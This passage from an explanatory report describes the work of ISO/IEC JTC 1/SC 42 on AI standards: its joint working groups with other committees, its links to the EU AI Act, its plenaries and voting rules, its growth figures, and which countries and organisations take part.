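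Six months later, in Versailles, SC 42 created a new testing series, 42119. It began with an overview of testing (Part 2) and a specification on verification and validation (Part 3). These evidently replaced 29119-11 and TS 17847, the two projects listed for JWG 2 in SC 42's meeting timetable that year. The change took AI testing out of SC 7's numbering, and it is unclear whether SC 7 will still maintain the overview.

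By September 2025 the committees had extended JWG 2's remit beyond testing. Part 3 already went beyond the group's title by covering verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs. Testing is only one way to do either. The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 business plan lists seven more possible parts, including one on systems that keep learning after release. Such systems pose one of the harder problems because their behavior may change after testing, but that part is at least five years away.

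Another planned part was an ontology, a formal map of testing concepts and their relationships, which JWG 2 expected to work on by September 2026. But in July 2026, ISO (2026) listed a "software testing ontology" among its new work items as a proposal in SC 7's own WG 26, with a ballot due to end on 29 September. The proposal is numbered 29119-16, the number SC 42 had contested. SC 7 seems to have kept the number and changed the subject to one that applies to all software. If so, the settlement is reasonable, because the joint group keeps the testing of machine learning.

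### Functional safety, with IEC SC 65A

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as one that stops a press when someone reaches into it. SC 65A, a subcommittee of IEC's industrial automation committee (TC 65), is responsible for the basic standard, IEC 61508. Engineers who follow it specify a safety function precisely and check the design against the specification. This is hard to do with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data.

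SC 42 had the expertise on neural networks, but safety engineers were unlikely to adopt new methods without SC 65A's support. BSI says the joint group's guidance is more credible because it combines established safety methods with AI expertise.

The work started within SC 42. WG 3 began a technical report in April 2020, and a year later SC 42 invited SC 65A to comment. The report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers three situations:

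- AI carries out a safety function, as when a camera system recognises a person and stops a machine.
- Conventional safety equipment protects people from a machine that AI controls, for instance by limiting a robot's speed.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

SC 42 and SC 65A planned a specification, TS 22440, to add requirements, and formed JWG 4 to write it. SC 42 approved the group in April 2023 and SC 65A in July. In April 2024 SC 42 split the specification into separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, all covering the same three situations and due for publication on 1 April 2026.

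The group missed that date by a wide margin. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 10 April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*, a record from Serbia's standards body, ISS. The next step is a joint ballot of SC 42, SC 65A and the European AI committee. The September 2025 business plan already allowed up to three years for publication. After that, JWG 4 may turn the series into full International Standards.

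JWG 4's other project, TS 25223, covers how to measure the uncertainty of an AI system's outputs. This matters for safety because a machine that detects an unreliable result can slow down or stop.

### Health, with ISO TC 215

SC 42 and ISO's health informatics committee, TC 215, approved JWG 3 in July and August 2022. TC 215 knows how hospitals record and exchange patient data but needs SC 42's help to describe AI systems. The group's healthcare part of ISO/IEC 22989 is meant to settle terms that can cause confusion between the two fields. For example, "validation" in machine learning often means checking a model during development on data kept out of training, while in medicine it usually means showing that a test or tool works for its intended purpose.

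JWG 3's technical report on uses of AI in health informatics, TR 18988, has progressed slowly. In October 2024 SC 42 moved it to a 36-month timetable over Japan's objection. JWG 3's convenor and one of the report's editors are Japanese, but officers and editors do not represent their national bodies.

JWG 3 is planning two more documents. One is a risk management framework for healthcare AI software that is not a medical device, since other committees already cover medical devices. The other would set criteria for judging whether an organisation is ready to use AI in clinical care. The group is also checking whether several SC 42 projects, including the functional safety series, need special requirements for healthcare.

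Sources disagree about which committee runs JWG 3. SC 42's September 2025 business plan and a late-2024 list from India's national body, BIS, both place the group under SC 42. But in June 2026 ISO's website called it ISO/TC 215/JWG 3 and listed it among the groups for which another committee is responsible.

Most likely, SC 42 ran the group at first and TC 215 has since taken over. ISO's page is the most recent of the three sources, and ISO keeps the register of its groups. The group's full title has also changed, from naming SC 42 first in BIS's list to naming TC 215 first on ISO's page. SC 42 may still manage individual documents, because the Directives let committees assign administration project by project. SC 42 agreed to ballot the healthcare vocabulary and rescheduled TR 18988 in 2024.

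### Language, certification, finance and sustainability

JWG 5 works with TC 37, ISO's committee on language and terminology, on software that analyses or generates human language. TC 37 brings knowledge of how languages differ, which matters because a method that works in English may fail in another language or dialect. TR 23281 surveys the tasks such software performs and the competing names for them. ISO/IEC 23282 specifies how to evaluate the results. SC 42 had planned to publish it in October 2025, but in September 2025 the group still listed the enquiry ballot as work for the coming year.

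JWG 6 works with CASCO, which writes ISO's general rules for testing, inspection and certification. SC 42 agreed to the group in October 2024 and administers it. Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and provides little evidence of whether a particular AI system works. JWG 6's first project, ISO/IEC 42007, is a framework for people who design assessment schemes for the systems themselves. The April list from ISO (2026) includes two further proposals, one on whether a system produces correct results and the other on how to describe the system under assessment. The description matters because an AI system can change with every update, and a certificate has to state what the assessor examined.

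CASCO's principles also affect SC 42's other groups. One principle is that a standard should leave open whether a company, its customer or an independent body checks compliance, so WG 3 removed self-assessment and third-party audits from the scope of its standard on AI-enhanced nudging.

SC 42 and TC 68, ISO's financial services committee, formed JWG 7 in the year to September 2025. Its first project is a study of what standards the financial industry needs for AI.

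In April 2024, SC 42 and SC 39, the JTC 1 subcommittee on sustainability, IT and data centres, set up a joint advisory group to consider the environmental effects of AI and its use on environmental problems. An advisory group can recommend projects but cannot write standards, which suited a subject where the committees had not yet decided what to write. SC 42 renewed the group in October 2024.

SC 42 does not appear to have formed another joint working group in the first half of 2026. At its May 2026 plenary, ISO/IEC JTC 1 assigned resource-efficient software to SC 39, which plans a technical report with experts from SC 7 and SC 42. SC 42 has also discussed possible joint work with ISO's cinematography committee, TC 36.

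### The European committee and the AI Act

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Its standards have a legal role under the EU AI Act that SC 42's do not have on their own. Companies can follow harmonised standards, which the European bodies prepare at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

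European and international committees can share a project under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN or the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC. One side leads the drafting, and both vote on the same text in parallel. If both approve, the text becomes both an international and a European standard.

SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21 in October 2021 and a year later set up an ad hoc group to consider European projects for joint development. In October 2024, SC 42 asked the group to consider whether it should be disbanded, with such projects going directly to a ballot instead.

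Sharing projects has delayed work, including WG 3's documents on bias and transparency. The nudging standard started from a JTC 21 draft, but this saved less time than expected. According to Filip, staff had to transfer the text by hand between the European and ISO drafting systems, and JTC 21 supplied the wrong details for the editor. Participants at the first international meetings then agreed on major changes to the draft. Better software could prevent some of these delays, but involving experts from more countries will still lead to more changes.

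The content of the standards is a greater difficulty. Filip connects WG 3's need for more verifiable requirements to the relationship with JTC 21. Adding them would help, but an international standard must also suit countries with no equivalent of the AI Act. Their national bodies have little reason to accept a requirement just because EU law requires it, and JTC 21 cannot rely on a standard that omits it.

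SC 42's 2025 business plan lists how the two agreements apply as a resolved challenge, but the only resolution it describes is continued cooperation on many projects, along with talks with JTC 1's leadership and the ISO and IEC secretariats. The difficulty may arise partly because SC 42 belongs to both ISO and IEC, while each agreement covers only one of them.

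## Meetings, decisions and growth

SC 42 holds two plenaries a year, usually in April and October. Its working groups do much of their drafting in online calls between plenaries. Each autumn, SC 42 sends JTC 1 a business plan, which JTC 1 considers at its November plenary.

### Plenaries since 2018

SC 42 held its first four plenaries in Beijing (April 2018), Sunnyvale (October 2018), Dublin (April 2019) and Tokyo (October 2019). The next six, from April 2020 to October 2022, were online because of the pandemic. SC 42 had tentatively planned to meet in Paris, Moscow, Salerno and Sydney in 2021 and 2022. France hosted a plenary in Versailles in 2024 and Sydney hosted one in 2025, but neither Moscow nor Salerno is on the schedule through 2027.

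SC 42's plenaries have been hybrid since the April 2023 meeting in Berlin. Later plenaries were held six months apart in Vienna, Seoul, Versailles, New Delhi and Sydney. According to SC 42's 2025 business plan, about 250 people attend, half in person and half online. Standards Australia expected more than 180 experts in Sydney in October 2025, while Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reports over 350 experts from 70 countries in New Delhi. Seventy countries would have been nearly the whole membership, so that number probably refers to SC 42's members rather than the countries that attended.

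JTC 1's public list of future SC 42 meetings is out of date, so ISO's calendar is a better guide. SC 42 held its 17th plenary in Singapore on 20–24 April 2026, its first in Southeast Asia. Enterprise Singapore's opening-day press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), gives an expected attendance of more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts. ISO scheduled the next plenary for Montréal on 26–30 October 2026, two weeks before JTC 1's meeting in Malahide, Ireland.

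The decisions of both 2026 plenaries are largely unknown because SC 42 does not seem to have published the resolutions. The Singapore agenda included the host's proposal for a standard on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which was already listed in ISO's catalogue when the meeting opened. Seven months earlier, SC 42 had reserved the same number in its business plan for a long-term document on systems that keep learning, so a national body with a worked-out proposal can evidently move ahead of work already on the roadmap.

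The provisional hosts for the 2027 plenaries are Brazil in April and Portugal in October. The Brazil meeting would be SC 42's first plenary in Latin America. The committee has never held one in Africa.

### The Versailles week

The October 2024 plenary in Versailles is the best documented. According to SC 42's timetable, the opening plenary ran from 11:00 to 18:00 on Monday and assigned items to the groups. The groups met in parallel from 09:00 to 18:00 on Tuesday through Thursday. A group typically began with those items, moved on to its drafts, and used its last sessions to write recommendations. The closing plenary took up Friday afternoon.

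The timetable included nine working groups, all five of SC 42's own and four joint ones. It also had sessions for an advisory group on sustainability and for ad hoc groups on security and on European projects. A country therefore needed about nine delegates to have someone in every group. The organisers eased some clashes by having the health group join WG 4 for its discussions of human-machine teaming.

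A drafting committee of five experts worked with the chair and the committee manager to turn the recommendations into resolutions. The closing plenary passed 34 resolutions in a five-hour session. The Seoul meeting had also produced 34.

Most of the 34 resolutions were routine, such as convenor appointments, new liaisons and revised dates. According to the committee's record, 21 passed unanimously, four with abstentions but no objections, and nine despite at least one objection. The United Kingdom objected six times and the United States four. The resolutions do not include reasons for the objections, but two of the British ones were to extra time for late projects, so schedules may have been part of the concern.

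### How a recommendation becomes a ballot

Resolution 360, on guidance for the quality of generative AI output, drew more objections than any other resolution. It started as a recommendation from WG 4. The proposal needed a completed form and a draft outline to go further. The form listed Shrikant Bhat of India as the nominated editor, and the resolution assigned the future project to WG 2.

On Friday the plenary asked the committee manager to launch a 12-week ballot, despite objections from Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg and Switzerland abstained. The plenary was deciding only whether to hold the ballot, so the objectors could still vote against the project itself. The project evidently passed that ballot, because the September 2025 business plan lists the subject among SC 42's new areas of work.

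SC 42 took similar decisions on six other new projects that afternoon. The plenary sent five to a ballot and directly registered the sixth, a technical report on data profiles.

| New project | Editor from | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine-learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Luxembourg, South Korea, Sweden |
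| Removing identifying information from training data | India | United States | Brazil |
| Data profiles (technical report) | South Korea | France | None |
| Assessing reliability | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| Template for ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | Australia, Brazil |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None | Brazil |
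| Quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |

All seven editors came from Asia, and all the objections came from Europe, the United States and Australia. Regional rivalry is one possible explanation, but there are others. Germany and the United Kingdom already had four editorships each and may have thought that SC 42 was taking on too much. The Asian countries also did not act as a bloc, since South Korea abstained on the Chinese proposal. Brazil abstained on all six ballots, perhaps because it had no agreed national position.

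### How SC 42 counts votes

SC 42 can also make decisions between plenaries through a committee internal ballot, an online vote of its national bodies. It used one in 2024 for the proposal on managing the risks of generative AI. Filip reports 79.3% support, with 23 votes in favour, six against and 11 abstentions.

ISO leaves abstentions out of the calculation, so the 23 votes in favour are a share of 29 and not of 40:

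23 ÷ (23 + 6) = 79.3%

If abstentions had counted, support would have been 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, which is below the two-thirds a formal proposal needs. The treatment of abstentions can therefore determine whether a project is approved.

The rule is reasonable because a country that abstains for lack of expertise should not be able to block a proposal. But it can make support look broader than it is. More than a quarter of the countries that replied to this ballot abstained, as did more than a quarter in the second ballot on WG 3's bias document, where 28 votes to one counted as 96.6% approval. The requirement that five countries promise experts is meant to prevent proposals that many countries approve but few work on. It does not always succeed, as the shortage of contributors to WG 3's robustness standard shows.

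### The work between plenaries

WG 3 alone held 41 online calls between the Seoul plenary in April 2024 and the Versailles plenary in October, or nearly two a week. It held six calls each on human oversight and its roadmap, and five each on ethics and reliability.

At least 15 of the 41 calls were about the roadmap or ideas that were not yet approved projects. An expert who wants to influence what SC 42 writes, and not only how it words a draft, has to attend these early discussions too. The overdue specification on explainability had no calls in this period because only editing remained.

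These calls are the main cost of taking part. A company can pay an employee to attend them, but a small charity or a standards body with few staff may not be able to. Anyone who follows several groups also faces scheduling clashes, as SC 42 acknowledges in its business plan.

### Growth in numbers

The first row of the table below covers December 2020. The September 2024 row is calculated from the changes reported in the following year's business plan, so its membership and project figures are approximate.

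| Date | P-members | O-members | Published | In development | Outside organisations in liaison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | 6 | 22 | 8 |
| September 2024 | About 65 with O-members | See previous column | 32 | At least 52 | Not public |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 40 | 61 | 26 |
| June 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | 29 |

The September 2025 plan also counts more than 800 individual experts and more than 85 liaisons in total, including those with other committees. The new joint groups on certification and finance account for part of the year's growth. In June 2026, ISO credited SC 42 with 59 standards that contribute to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. That number is not comparable with the 40 publications, since it probably includes drafts.

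SC 42's membership grew by about 60% from December 2020 to September 2025, and the number of projects in development almost tripled. The publication rate rose much less, from about seven documents a year between December 2020 and September 2024 to eight in the year after that. In that last year SC 42 added 17 projects, about twice as many as it finished.

Some delay is normal, because a project that started in 2025 may not be due until 2028. But if 61 projects each took three years, SC 42 would publish about 20 a year. Either its output is about to rise sharply or many of these projects will run late. Late projects are more likely, given the extensions granted at Versailles.

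Membership figures also overstate how many countries are active. SC 42 had 75 national bodies in September 2025, but the Singapore hosts expected just over 35 of them at the meeting, and 40 replied to the 2024 ballot on generative AI risk. About half the members seem to be active.

### Who proposes and edits

SC 42 says in its business plan that developing countries make up a third of its members, or about 25 countries. It does not say how many of them are P-members, and membership alone does not give a country much influence over a draft.

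Editorships are a better test. The Versailles resolutions name editors for eight new items, including a preliminary one on language processing edited by an American. With the 27 editorships that SC 42 renewed, the total is 35. India, Japan and South Korea have five each, Germany and the United Kingdom four each, and China and the United States three each. India and China are the only developing countries with any of the 35, although a Ugandan was already editing the report on human-machine teaming.

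India's role has grown more clearly than any other country's. It had two of the 27 renewed editorships but three of the eight new ones, and it hosted the next plenary. At the opening in New Delhi, Nidhi Khare, a senior official in India's consumer affairs department, said the country was ready to take a larger part in shaping AI standards, according to Construction World.

At a November 2026 briefing, China reported leading 29 foundational standards, according to People's Daily Online, but this figure cannot be read as its share of SC 42's work. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a Chinese account of the same briefing, describes the 29 as work in ISO and IEC and does not mention SC 42. If all 29 belonged to SC 42, they would be more than a quarter of everything it had published or was developing in September 2025, a much larger share than the Versailles lists show. Those lists do not cover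 every SC 42 project, so China's true share is probably between what they show and what the 29 would imply.

At the briefing, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) gave one specific example, saying that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led data quality standard from 2024, as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. That would be real influence, but a technical reference is much weaker than a harmonised standard.

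China also prepares for this work at a high level. *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes a symposium that CESI held in Beijing 12 days before the Singapore plenary. More than 30 senior figures and experts from research institutes and companies, including Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime, attended, along with officials from three government bodies.

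Counts by country don't show which companies the participants work for. David Filip, for example, convenes WG 3 through Ireland's national body, and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026) lists him as a senior director at Huawei's research centre in Ireland. This is not irregular, since somebody has to pay for an expert's time. Companies also help pay for the meetings. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were among the sponsors in Sydney.

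### Civil society

Of the 29 outside organisations in liaison with SC 42 in June 2026, only about four clearly represent consumers, workers or the wider public. Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies as well as non-profits, were already among the eight organisations in liaison in December 2020. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has joined since, but only in the more limited Category C.

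Most of the other additions are industry associations, technical bodies and intergovernmental organisations, such as the Cloud Security Alliance, MedTech Europe and UNESCO. Civil society groups can also send experts through a national body. Liaison lists do not include these experts, who would still need to find time for the calls. On this evidence, the formal route is open to civil society, but few groups have used it.

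### Criticism of the pace, and SC 42's replies

Little detailed criticism of SC 42's speed or openness has been published, and the closest comes from its supporters. Galvez (2026), in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*, reports that officials at the Singapore plenary called for earlier standard-setting and said inclusive participation was key to adoption. They had an interest in arguing this because Singapore was promoting its own proposed standard that week, but slowness is a real problem. A 36-month project approved at that meeting would not finish until April 2029.

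At a side event, speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology discussed where AI standards fall short. According to AI Verify Foundation, speakers repeatedly said that methods for checking AI systems have to keep up with the systems. They also discussed work before formal standardisation, such as trying out tests in practice. This could save time later, because experts would start drafting with evidence of what works.

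Potter (2025), a standards consultant who followed the Sydney plenary from a distance, is more positive. In *Watching the Shift*, he describes SC 42 as a new centre of gravity whose documents every other technical committee must take into account. If he is right, delays in SC 42's work matter more, because other committees may have to wait for its terms and methods.

SC 42's business plan lists the strain of growth among the challenges it identified in 2024 and gives its responses:

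- **Editors:** the committee manager and experienced editors designed training modules, and a new ad hoc group studies good practice for proposals.
- **Overlapping calls:** SC 42 surveyed national bodies about their difficulties and adjusted the scheduling of calls and the format of plenaries.
- **Outreach:** the leadership worked with national bodies and outside organisations, which led to the OECD's project and an initial work plan with the World Economic Forum.

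The plan is too generous in describing these challenges as resolved. Training should help with the slow editing that delayed several WG 3 documents, and better proposals might attract fewer objections. But a survey only identifies the problem with calls, and the plan gives no figures showing that clashes have decreased. None of the measures limits the number of new projects, which is the most direct cause of the workload. The plan itself says the challenges may persist as SC 42 grows.

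SC 42 has run public workshops twice a year, where people outside the committee can comment on its work and suggest topics. In September 2025, the committee did not know whether ISO, IEC or both would continue to produce the workshops, or in what format.

Training for countries with less experience continued in 2026. Around the Singapore plenary, ISO ran a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. The week before, ANSI taught a three-day course for East Asia and the Pacific. ANSI's agenda, *Broad-Based Foundational Training Workshop on International AI Standardization* (2026), lists speakers from the US Embassy and the State Department on the first morning, so the course evidently served American diplomacy as well as new members.
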